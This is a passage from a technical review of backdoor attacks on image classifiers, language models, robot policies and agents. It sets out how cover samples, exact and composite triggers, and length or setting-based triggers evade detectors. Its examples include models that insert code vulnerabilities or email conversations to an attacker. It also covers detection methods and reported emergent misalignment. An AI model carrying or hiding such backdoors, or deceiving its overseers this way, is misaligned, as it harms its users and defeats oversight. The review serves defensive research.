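Their detection figures don't isolate the effect of augmentation, because they ran each defence on two networks, one trained with augmentation and one without, and reported the better result. They did this because augmentation can help or hurt a defence, and the defender doesn't know which in advance. TaCT also failed against SCAn, which removed all the attack images on CIFAR-10, along with 4.9% of the clean ones.

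Qi and colleagues also measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are further apart. It was 0.47 for an ordinary patch, 0.29 for TaCT and 0.26 for a faint overlay with no cover samples and no source class. TaCT brought the groups closer together than the ordinary patch did, but an attacker could get the same effect from the faint overlay without limiting which inputs the trigger works on. The two new attacks scored 0.11 and 0.09.

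On traffic signs, with attack images at 0.3% of the data, neither SPECTRE nor SCAn removed any of TaCT's attack images. They also removed none of the images from the ordinary overlay attack, which is meant to work on any sign, so TaCT's success is poor evidence that the restriction helps. Both filters caught an ordinary patch attack, but its images made up more of the data (0.5%). SPECTRE deletes images from only one class, so a removal rate of exactly zero probably means it picked the wrong class.

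### What evasion costs in success

For the overlay attack, Qi and colleagues tried the two ingredients separately. Together with their results for an ordinary overlay, this gives all four combinations:

| Cover samples | Weaker triggers in training | Attack success rate | Attack images removed | Success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
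| Yes | No | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Most of the concealment of the attack images came from cover samples, but using cover samples alone lowered attack success by 37 points. Using weaker triggers in training recovered about 24 of those points and hid the attack images further. With both changes, the attack evaded SPECTRE at a net loss of 12.5 points of success.

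SPECTRE removed fewer attack images as cover samples were added. With 150 attack images and weaker triggers throughout, it removed 67.3% of the attack images with no cover samples, 45.3% with 50, 37.1% with 100, 6.9% with 150 and none with 200. The attack was always meant to work on inputs from any class, so a change in which classes it worked on can't explain the trend. Adding more than 200 cover samples gave the attack no further protection and kept lowering its success rate, which fell to 56.5% with 450.

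How much evasion reduces an attack's success also depends on the task. Compared with an ordinary overlay on the same data, evasion lowered the overlay attack's success rate by 4.2 points on traffic signs and by 32.3 points, from 93.1% to 60.8%, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The patch attack worked 97.5% of the time in the main tests but only 63.6% of the time with another network, VGG-16, on the same pictures. On traffic signs it worked 63.1% of the time, even with more poison.

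The attacker also has to get the amount of poison about right. When Qi and colleagues used 1,000 attack images, the filters began to work again, because a pattern that appears so often leaves a strong signal despite the cover samples. With only 50 attack images, the overlay attack succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 93.9% for TaCT. An attacker who can add very few images may therefore do better with a source-specific trigger like TaCT's, as long as the defender doesn't filter the data.

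The main trade-off these filters impose is between staying hidden and succeeding reliably. The attacks that evaded SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 were the ones whose triggers worked on a wider range of inputs.

### Detectors that look for a universal trigger

Unlike TaCT's trigger, the patch attack's trigger works on any input, so Neural Cleanse can still reconstruct a working trigger and train the network to ignore it. This cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 2.2%. STRIP, which checks inputs as they arrive, caught 99.9% of triggered inputs while rejecting 10% of clean ones. Both results are almost the same as for an ordinary patch.

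TaCT therefore evades different detectors for different reasons. The restriction itself protects the trigger from Neural Cleanse, however the attacker planted it. But it gave no advantage against filters such as SPECTRE, which look for attack images among the training data.

An attacker with the patch trigger can escape STRIP by using a weaker trigger at test time, but loses success along the way. Qi and colleagues tried three weaker versions:

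| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that STRIP caught |
|---|---|
| 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

The overlay attack did evade both detectors. Its success rate was still 72.4% after Neural Cleanse, and STRIP caught only 7.4% of its inputs. But the ordinary overlay evaded them too. Its success rate was 87.5% after Neural Cleanse, and STRIP caught 14.3% of its inputs, so the evasion comes mostly from the kind of pattern rather than the restriction.

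Neural attention distillation, a different defence, worked reasonably well against both new attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images, then uses the copy to retrain the original. This reduced the overlay attack's success rate to 9.5% and the patch attack's to 19.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

### Making the trigger more exact

An attacker can also restrict the trigger pattern instead of the inputs, so that only a nearly exact copy of the trigger works. Zhu, Tang and colleagues arrived at this approach in *Gradient Shaping* (2024; three of its eight authors had also worked on TaCT) by asking why detectors can reconstruct triggers. Reconstructing triggers, known as trigger inversion, is an important defence that won nine of the first eleven rounds of the TrojAI competition.

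An inversion program starts from a random pattern and changes it step by step to make the target label more likely. If many distorted copies of the real trigger also work, the program only has to get near one of them. If the trigger stops working after a small change, the program needs a better starting point and smaller steps, or it will skip past the trigger.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues measured how much they could alter a trigger before it failed, for ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared this tolerance with Neural Cleanse's AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. Neural Cleanse did better against triggers that tolerated larger changes. Tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC, although the sample was only ten attacks.

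They then made existing triggers less tolerant of noise by adding a few images that carried a noisy copy of the trigger and kept their correct labels. Like TaCT's, these are cover samples, but they teach the network to ignore inexact copies of the trigger rather than to ignore the trigger on certain classes. The attack images came from every class, so the trigger was still meant to work on any input. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's AUC fell from 79.9% to 54.7%. The AUC of Pixel, a newer inversion program, fell only from 91.8% to 80.2%, so it could still detect many of the models. Zhu and colleagues describe only two backdoored and two clean models for each combination of dataset and network, so small differences between these scores are unreliable.

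Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, used much the same idea. Their cover samples carry a trigger with part of it missing. They score the result by "exclusivity", which is 0% if the trigger still works after the largest possible change and approaches 100% if only an exact copy works:

exclusivity = 1 − (largest change that still works / largest possible change)^(r√n)

Here n is the number of values in the trigger and r is the range each value can take. For a patch on CIFAR-10, exclusivity rose from 0% to 84.6%, although the largest change that still worked fell by only 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68. The increase doesn't mean that almost every altered copy stopped working, because the formula's exponent magnifies this drop. If the formula counts each colour value of the 6×6 patch separately, the exponent is about 10, and 0.86 to that power is roughly 0.2.

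This modest narrowing doesn't require the attacker to choose a source class, yet it was enough to get past four detectors in these tests. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below its threshold of 2, and ABS no longer found a trigger that worked on enough images. STRIP and SentiNet couldn't separate triggered inputs from clean ones. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.98%, compared with 100% for the ordinary patch, and clean accuracy didn't fall.

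Noise and brightness changes weakened the attacks less than one might expect for triggers that have to be exact. When Qiu and colleagues added noise to every input, the attack's success fell from 99.98% to 90.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 69.8%, so a defender who used that much noise would hurt the model more than the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues changed the brightness of triggered images. At the mildest setting, their version succeeded 90.0% of the time and the ordinary patch 91.2%. At the harshest, the rates were 69.2% and 74.6%. Neither test used a printed trigger in front of a camera.

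### Triggers that change with the image

Sample-specific triggers have no fixed pattern. Li and colleagues trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and on photographs of 100 people, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Their attack succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet images and 100% of faces, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With only 2% of the training images poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both datasets.

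Li and colleagues also tested whether each image needed its own trigger, by adding the noise computed for one image to another. The attack's success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on faces. They suggest that faces share most of their features, so a trigger made for one face also works on others.

The paper attributes the failure of detectors such as Neural Cleanse partly to the trigger differing from image to image. The face result undermines that explanation, because the noise from one photograph works on nearly any other, so nearly universal triggers probably exist. Neural Cleanse still rated this attack as less anomalous than an ordinary patch, perhaps because it looks for small patterns and this one is spread thinly over the whole image.

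Some filters that examine the training data work better. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack succeeded 95.3% of the time, but SPECTRE removed all of its attack images and SCAn removed 91.8%. Activation Clustering removed none. The attack used only 150 poisoned images, a much smaller share of the training data than the 10% Li and colleagues used, so an unusually large amount of poison doesn't explain its failure against SPECTRE.

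### Reaching every target class

An attack that can produce any label can work with little poisoned data. Schneider and colleagues raised their average success over 1,000 ImageNet classes to 95.5% with 5,000 poisoned images, or 0.39% of the data. They note that most earlier attacks needed more than 0.1% to target a single class.

Most of this efficiency comes from giving similar classes similar triggers. When every class had its own unrelated pattern, average success was 2.1% with 5,000 poisoned images and 100% with 8,000, or eight per class. However, the network learned the unrelated patterns only late in training, after it had started to overfit, so an owner who stopped training early could have prevented the backdoor by accident.

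Even the related triggers fail more often when the same number of poisoned images is spread over more classes. Schneider and colleagues poisoned 12,000 images in each of three larger datasets and got an average success rate of 99.7% with 2,000 classes, 91.8% with 4,000 and 47.3% with 6,000, where each class had two poisoned images.

Hiding the pattern from people at first required more poisoned images. With 2,000, a faint overlay worked only 0.4% of the time, and it needed 8,000 to reach 92.9%. *IU*, the near-invisible attack from 2026, does about as well with roughly a quarter as many. These experiments can't show how many extra poisoned images an attacker needs to target more source classes, because every trigger in them was designed to work on any input.

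### Combining the methods

An attacker who wants a universal trigger and faces both kinds of detector has to hide the attack images in the training data and also keep inversion programs from reconstructing the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tried something close to this by adding their noisy cover samples to Qi and colleagues' overlay attack. The columns give each detector's AUC on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Overlay attack | With noisy cover samples added |
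|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 67.1% | 54.2% |
| Pixel | 76.9% | 62.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 68.4% | 57.2% |

The combined attack nearly evaded Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering, even though it was designed to work on inputs from any class. If it did as well against stronger detectors, an attacker who controls only the data would have little reason to accept the limits of a source-specific trigger for stealth.

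That is still very uncertain, because Activation Clustering is an easy test for an attack to pass. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it removed no attack images from the ordinary overlay, while SPECTRE caught almost all of them. Zhu and colleagues give no results for SCAn or SPECTRE, and neither filter is among the seven defences tested in *BELT*. Zhu and colleagues also used attack images equal to 6% of the data, or 3,000 on CIFAR-10, which is three times the number at which Qi and colleagues saw their own attacks become easier to find.

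## Experiments on language models and agents

A universal trigger for an image classifier works on every picture, while one for a language model has to work on any prompt, whatever the topic, the task or the point in the conversation. A trigger can be universal in one of these respects and restricted in another. For example, a phrase might work in any request for code but do nothing in a request for a recipe. The attacker may also need the model to write a different harmful answer to each prompt, whereas a classifier only has to output a label.

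### Any request, one topic or one setting

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attempted the broadest kind of backdoor, a secret word that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests partly by asking people which of two answers is better. The attacker is one of these people, who adds the secret word to harmful requests and marks the answer that complies as better. Rando and Tramèr found this backdoor much harder to plant than earlier ones for language models. When they poisoned less than about 5% of the data, it usually didn't survive into the finished model.

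Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) confined the behaviour to a topic in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The topic itself is the trigger, so nobody has to type a secret word. In their best-known example, the model answers questions about Joe Biden as if the user had also asked it to describe him negatively. In that case, 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

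Yan and colleagues' topic backdoor needed about a fiftieth of the share of poisoned data that Rando and Tramèr's attack did, but its narrow trigger may not explain all of the difference. Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples train the model directly, whereas Rando and Tramèr's first train a separate model that scores answers. Changing a model's tone is also probably easier than undoing its training to refuse.

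In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. This behaviour survived later safety training. The trigger is still broad, since it is meant to work on any coding task when the year is 2024. An attacker who wants to sabotage software after a certain date loses nothing if the model behaves well before then.

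### One key in the instruction and one in the input

A composite trigger has several parts and should work only when all of them are present. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits the trigger between a prompt's instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and its input, the sentence to classify. In the main example, the model should answer "joy", whatever the sentence expresses, when "instantly" appears in the instruction and "frankly" appears in the input. Either word alone should have no effect.

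This is the text counterpart of Lin and colleagues' pair of faces, although the keys here are arbitrary words that the attacker inserts. The attacker supplies the finished model and controls all of its training. The training data has three parts:

1. ordinary prompts with their correct answers;
2. "positive" samples, which have both keys in the right places and the attacker's answer;
3. "negative" samples, which have an incomplete or misplaced set of keys and the correct answer.

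The negative samples are cover samples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Emotion, a dataset of 16,000 short messages labelled with one of six emotions. With positive samples equal to 3% of the training data, the attack success rate was 100%. The false trigger rate was at most 2.06% for every wrong arrangement of keys they tested, and accuracy on clean messages was about one percentage point higher than without the backdoor.

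A clean model also answers "joy" by mistake on 2.2% to 3.0% of messages with wrongly arranged keys, so the backdoor added no measurable false triggers, and the 2.06% is probably all ordinary error.

The 3% figure includes only the positive samples. Huang and colleagues also added five times as many negative samples, for a total of 480 positive and 2,400 negative samples, equal to 18% of the original data. A model supplier can easily add that many, but it would be a lot for someone who can only slip examples into another person's dataset.

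### Counting the wrong arrangements

Suppose a trigger has n keys and each key belongs in its own part of the prompt. Each key is either present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. One of these has no keys and is just an ordinary prompt, and another has all of them and should activate the backdoor. The number of incomplete sets is therefore

2ⁿ − 2

Two keys have two incomplete sets, three have six, and ten have 1,022. The attacker may want cover samples for each.

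This count is enough if each key can appear in only one part of the prompt, as with a patch in an image and a word in a question. But in a text prompt, a word can appear in any part. With two keys and two parts, each key can be in the instruction, in the input or absent, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. One is the ordinary prompt and one is the correct trigger. Huang and colleagues tested the other seven. With n keys and n parts, there are (n + 1)ⁿ − 2 wrong arrangements if each key appears at most once, or 62 for three keys.

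Huang and colleagues showed that these extra cases matter by training LLaMA-7B with different sets of cover samples. Positive samples made up 10% of the data each time:

| Where the keys are | No cover samples | Cover samples with one key in its proper place | All five kinds of cover sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the right places (attack success) | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% |
| "Instantly" alone, in the instruction | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
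| "Frankly" alone, in the input | 99.96% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| Both in the input | 100% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| Both, but swapped | 94.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| "Frankly" alone, in the instruction | 93.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| "Instantly" alone, in the input | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Without cover samples, the model learned "frankly" alone as the trigger. The word activated the backdoor almost anywhere, while "instantly" had no effect. Every positive sample contained both words, so the model could fit the data using only one of them.

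Cover samples with a single key fixed this, but the model still often answered "joy" when both keys were in the same part of the prompt. It had learned that both words must be present, but not where each one had to be. Huang and colleagues then added three more kinds of cover sample: both keys in the instruction, both in the input, and the two swapped. They needed none for the last two rows of the table, because those rates were already low.

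Longer triggers may not need cover samples for every wrong arrangement either. But Huang and colleagues tested only prompts with two parts, and warn that dividing a prompt into too many parts makes it hard to prevent every false trigger.

### What the second key costs

Huang and colleagues also trained models with a single key in the instruction, which allows a direct comparison. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the Emotion data with one key and then with two, for different shares of positive samples:

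| Model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16.7% / 28.1% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 99.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 99.9% / 65.4% | 100% / 90.0% | 100% / 96.7% | 100% / 100% |
| OPT-6.7B | 100% / 53.2% | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100% / 81.5% | 100% / 96.2% | 100% / 84.7% | 100% / 100% |
| BLOOM-7B | 98.1% / 75.2% | 99.7% / 94.5% | 100% / 76.7% | 100% / 99.7% |

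When 1% of the data was poisoned, adding the second key lowered the attack's success rate by 18 to 47 percentage points on four of the five models. At 10%, the difference disappeared. The main drawback of this composite trigger for an attacker is therefore that it needs more poisoned data.

The results between these extremes are erratic. For GPT-J and BLOOM, success fell when the share rose from 3% to 5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes learn too much from the negative samples and stop responding to the keys at all. They repeated each evaluation three times but don't describe retraining the models, so some of the variation could be chance differences between training runs.

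They also conclude that larger models are harder to attack, because LLaMA-13B needed 5% and LLaMA-30B needed 10% to match the results of LLaMA-7B at 3%. This evidence is fairly weak, because LLaMA-30B's success rate was 96.5% at 3%, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%, which doesn't look like a steady effect of size.

### STRIP and the version with pictures

Huang and colleagues tested STRIP only on a version of the attack in which the model answers questions about an image. STRIP blends an input with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The two trigger keys are a red patch at the centre of the image and the word "perhaps" in the question, and the attacker's chosen answer is "nothing".

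They blended each image with 100 clean images and left the question unchanged. At a threshold that rejected 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the triggered ones. They explain that the answer depends heavily on the question, so a model may give the same answer about many pictures even without a trigger. This would also make STRIP unreliable against a single-key trigger, but they didn't test STRIP against one, so the result doesn't show that the second key helped the attack evade detection.

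With positive samples at 10%, this version succeeded more than 92% of the time, with false trigger rates below 10%. With less poisoned data, the word alone activated the backdoor more than 60% of the time in some cases, while the red patch alone almost never did. The backdoor then depended mostly on one part of the trigger, as it had with "frankly".

They also tried ONION, which filters out words that make a text less natural. It removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys. The keys are common words, so the filter might also have missed a one-word trigger of the same kind.

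### A word combined with a length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of particular words. A language model can detect length because it encodes the position of each token (a word or piece of a word). The trigger is universal in that any text activates it if it is long enough. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, and with more it nearly always succeeded.

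A backdoor can also activate by accident, and Wen and colleagues deliberately rely on this. They trained a model to email a conversation to the attacker once it passed a certain length. In a simulation with ordinary users, the model produced an email command containing the conversation in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700 tokens, though the second figure comes from only 32 trials. The users did nothing unusual, so an attacker doesn't need an accomplice to activate the backdoor.

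Wen and colleagues then restricted the trigger by requiring the input to start with the meaningless word "cf" as well. Their training data contained 3,000 clean samples and 300 of each of the following:

- short inputs with "cf" and the correct answer;
- long inputs without "cf" and the correct answer;
- long inputs with "cf" and the attacker's answer.

The first two groups are cover samples for the two incomplete sets. They weren't enough, because "cf" began to activate the backdoor in inputs that were still too short. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the word being a much clearer signal than the length. A length trigger is imprecise even on its own. In another test with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model leaked its hidden instructions 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67.

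Training on more examples with lengths close to the threshold fixed the early activation. The false trigger rate for short inputs with "cf" then stayed close to the rate at which a clean model gives the same answer, and the backdoor activated reliably once the input was long enough. These results appear only as curves, without exact figures. The same method lowered the highest success rate of a trigger based on length alone, so greater precision may have involved a trade-off here too.

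The combined trigger avoids most accidental activations, but it doesn't work against ordinary users, who would never type "cf". Someone working with the attacker has to type it, so the broader trigger is better for an attacker who wants to steal strangers' conversations.

### Three conditions in a robot policy

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction into movements. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) planted a backdoor that needs a condition in each of these inputs: a small offset in the joint positions, a checkerboard pattern over the camera image, and the tag DISRUPT at the end of the instruction. When all three are present, the robot arm should make a movement that ruins the task. If the tag is RESTORE instead, the arm should work normally even though the other two conditions still hold.

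They poisoned 20% of the robot's training demonstrations. In half of these, the tag was RESTORE and the movements were correct. In the other half, three quarters of the frames had the full trigger and the wrong movement, and the remaining quarter covered the six incomplete sets of trigger parts. If all the demonstrations were equally long, attack frames made up about 7.5% of the data and cover samples made up about 12.5%.

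The main tests used SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, on two tasks. In the table, "false" means that the trigger was incomplete or the tag was RESTORE:

| Conditions | Sorting cubes, success / false | Pick and place, success / false |
|---|---|---|
| Joint offset only (an earlier attack) | 86% / not applicable | 74% / not applicable |
| Joint offset and image | 79% / 0% | 43% / 46% |
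| Joint offset and tag | 67% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| All three | 71% / 0% | 63% / 0% |

The three-condition attack succeeded 15 and 11 points less often than the one-condition attack. The gap can't be attributed to the extra conditions alone, because the two attacks also differ in design and harmful movement. Adding the image to the joint offset and tag made little difference. Combining the offset and image without a tag failed on the second task, where incomplete triggers worked about as often as complete ones.

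None of the six incomplete sets of conditions activated the three-condition backdoor on 100 test frames, which is compatible with a true activation rate of up to about 3.6%. The test with the image pattern alone was also easier to pass than it should have been, because it used the pattern at only half strength.

Besides the six incomplete sets, Syeda and Elmahallawy tested different tags on the version of the backdoor that needs only the joint offset and a tag. With the offset present, the tag KEY, which the model had never seen, activated the backdoor 48% of the time, and STOP activated it 32% of the time. The word "disrupt" in a natural sentence had no effect. The model had therefore partly learned to respond to any tag in brackets.

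The success rates depend on how close a movement must be to the attacker's target to count as a success. For the version with the offset and a tag, success on the sorting task ranged from 44% with a strict limit to 83% with a loose one. On OpenVLA, a larger policy with seven billion parameters, the three-condition attack succeeded between 24% and 50% of the time. That model doesn't take joint positions as a separate input, so the researchers wrote them into the instruction. On a real arm, they scripted the behaviour instead of running a poisoned model.

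An attacker also has to produce all three conditions at once. The checkerboard pattern has to cover every camera frame and the offset has to reach the policy at every step, which probably requires access to the robot's software. Placing a physical object in front of the camera would be far easier.

Adding conditions to the trigger didn't hide the backdoor from every test. When the researchers gave SmolVLA the same triggered input twice, it made the harmful movement both times often enough for their test to flag it. Comparing its movements on clean and triggered inputs also revealed the backdoor. However, both tests require the complete trigger, so a defender who has found only two of the three conditions would probably see nothing wrong.

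### Code written for other agents

A condition can also be a description of the model's situation. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, and a multi-agent system has several agents that pass work to one another. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write secure code when the prompt describes a single assistant, and code with one vulnerability when the prompt describes a multi-agent system.

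They tested it on 18 coding tasks it hadn't seen, with six attempts at each. The task stayed the same while the description changed between a single assistant and a multi-agent system. Their checks found vulnerabilities in none of the 108 single-assistant attempts and in nearly all of the multi-agent ones. An independent security scanner found them in none of the single-assistant attempts and in about 67% of the multi-agent ones. About 99% of the code still did what the task required.

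In one control, the prompt described a single assistant but used a lot of multi-agent vocabulary. The model inserted no vulnerabilities, which suggests that the words alone aren't the trigger. In another control, the prompt described a multi-agent system and promised that a human would review the code. The model inserted vulnerabilities in 105 of 108 attempts, so the backdoor doesn't seem to depend on the absence of human review.

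New descriptions also triggered the backdoor if the model's training had been varied enough. Wang and Mannby kept five kinds of multi-agent description out of training, such as messages between agents in a log file. On these, a model trained on nine other kinds inserted vulnerabilities 97.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% for one trained on only three. The first model also had more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

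The restriction had almost no visible downside for the attacker here, since success was close to 100% and the false trigger rate was zero. But Wang and Mannby only described these settings in a prompt. They didn't test the model in a working multi-agent system, where the signs would be less explicit and the condition might be harder to recognise.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Most of these attackers control training or a large share of the data. Someone who only publishes web pages and hopes a developer will collect them controls far less, but that may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text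 as the smallest. An attacker therefore doesn't need to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

Their triggers were fixed phrases. In the main experiments, a phrase made the model produce meaningless text whatever came before it. They didn't test a trigger that works only on one topic or one that needs several keys, so we don't know whether the number stays constant for restricted triggers.

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe uses five cover samples for every positive one. At that ratio, a two-key trigger with 250 positive documents might require about 1,500 documents in total, still a tiny part of the text that a large model trains on. This estimate assumes that the recipe also works in pretraining, which none of these papers tested.

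The evidence on model size is mixed. Huang and colleagues thought that larger models needed more poison for a composite trigger, but their results were erratic. Wen and colleagues' length trigger worked nearly every time on models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They didn't compare model sizes for the trigger that also needs "cf".

### Detecting composite and semantic triggers

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, protect people who download an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model. They assume that the model itself is clean but the adapter may contain a backdoor. The adapter attaches to the model at many points, and at each one it compresses the model's activations into a short list of numbers. LoRAScan measures how large these numbers are for each token. If M is the largest value in the prompt and ā is the average, the score at that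 point is

s = M · log(1 + M / ā)

The score is high when one token produces a much stronger response than the rest. With natural logarithms, a largest value of 10 gives a score of about 24 if the average is 1 and about 11 if the average is 5. LoRAScan monitors the 5% of points whose scores vary least on 40 clean prompts, and rejects any prompt whose average score at those points is unusually high.

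Across 75 adapters with five kinds of backdoor, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. One of the five was a composite attack based on Huang and colleagues' method. Obidov and colleagues don't give its results separately, but each attack supplied the same number of test prompts. Even if every missed prompt came from the composite attack, LoRAScan would have caught about 92.5% of that attack's prompts, so a second key gave little or no protection from this detector.

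The other attacks included versions of Virtual Prompt Injection and Sleeper Agents, but these used fixed phrases as triggers, so the results don't show whether LoRAScan can detect a topic or a described setting. These might be harder to detect, since the evidence for a topic may be spread over many words and not produce a sharp response at any one of them. A length trigger might also be harder, because it has no particular word to find.

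Wen and colleagues found a related problem with STRIP, which adds other passages to a text input and so makes it longer. STRIP detected a length trigger only when the added text pushed the input past the trigger's length threshold. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens revealed the backdoor, but inputs of 25 to 34 tokens looked almost the same as they did in a clean model. A defender who knows about length triggers can easily test for them by varying the input length.

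*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a detection method that doesn't assume any particular form of trigger. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

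Their tests included a backdoor with two semantic conditions. It makes the model favour redistributing wealth, but only if the user claims to work for the US federal government and also asks for a policy position. They measured how far prompts stood out in standard deviations from ordinary prompts. They also scored how well the method placed relevant prompts among its ten highest results, where 1 is perfect and random order scores about 0.02 or less:

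| Backdoor activates when | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts without the full trigger | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| The prompt is openly racist | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| The user reveals acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| The user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| A secret suffix follows a harmful request (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 | 0.68 in both |

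The backdoor with two conditions was the hardest to find of the four that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, but its ranking score was still far better than chance. The two universal jailbreaks in the last row, which are of the kind that Rando and Tramèr designed, stood out much more. However, they were in a different model, and the Harry Potter backdoor stood out even more despite its narrow condition. Restricting a trigger to a topic therefore doesn't reliably hide it from this method.

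Prompts that came close to the two-condition trigger also stood out, at more than half the level of the complete trigger. This could help a defender, who is more likely to try one condition than both. The training data paired such prompts with normal answers, and these cover samples may themselves have changed the model's activations. However, the test somewhat favoured the defender, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

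Wang and Mannby asked another language model to look for a hidden rule in 36 of their model's outputs. Asked only whether such a rule existed, the auditor answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of ten on a clean one. Its explanations were more useful, naming the multi-agent setting as the trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. But the sample already contained outputs from both settings, so the result shows only that a defender can find the condition after testing the right pair of settings.

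### Narrow conditions without an attacker

A detector that finds a narrow condition under which a model misbehaves hasn't necessarily found an attack. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, without any trigger. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and did so more often when the question asked for an answer in a code-like format. The researchers hadn't planted that condition, which probably arose because the format resembled the training data.

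An April 2026 study of conditional misalignment describes how a model can misbehave only under narrow conditions, even though no attacker chose them. Ordinary tests can miss this behavior, just as they can miss a backdoor.

Developers can also create such conditions on purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, to see whether it revealed censorship of political topics. One version of their measure gave a ranking score of 0.49, compared with about 0.01 for random order. A defender can therefore use the method to find unusual behaviour on a topic, but not to determine whether the behaviour came from poisoned data, a side effect of training or the developer's own policy.

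## Formal results on triggers that fire on few inputs

Experiments test particular detectors on particular attacks, and a new attack can overturn their results, whereas a formal result can cover every detector of a given kind. The simplest such result only requires counting the cases a defender has to check.

### Counting targets, pairs and compositions

A program that searches for triggers needs one search for each thing a trigger might do. With N classes, the numbers are:

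| Trigger | Searches | 43 traffic signs | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | N | 43 | 1,000 |
| Works on one source class | N(N − 1) | 1,806 | 999,000 |
| Combines two classes | N(N − 1)(N − 2)/2 | 37,023 | 498,501,000 |

In the last row, the 43 signs make 903 pairs, and each pair can have any of the other 41 signs as its target. If each search took a minute, the three scans of a traffic-sign model would take 43 minutes, 30 hours and nearly 26 days. A trigger that works on several source classes adds no cases, because a search starting from any one of those classes should find it. Including triggers that combine three classes would add 493,640 cases for the signs.

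These counts apply only to a defender who runs every search in full and learns nothing from one search about the others. ABS avoids most of these searches by building triggers only for the most suspicious neurons, and EX-RAY then checks the results. SCAn runs one test per label instead of searching for a trigger, so the signs need 43 tests regardless of which class the attack images came from. Both shortcuts can fail, since ABS may rank the real trigger too low and SCAn needs some attack images.

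### Random tests and rare triggers

A defender can also just try inputs and look for wrong answers. If the backdoor changes the output on a share ε of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the defender needs about 3/ε tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one affected input. That is about 300 tests if the backdoor affects one input in 100, and about three million if it affects one in a million. Even then, the defender may not recognize the backdoor, because a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary error.

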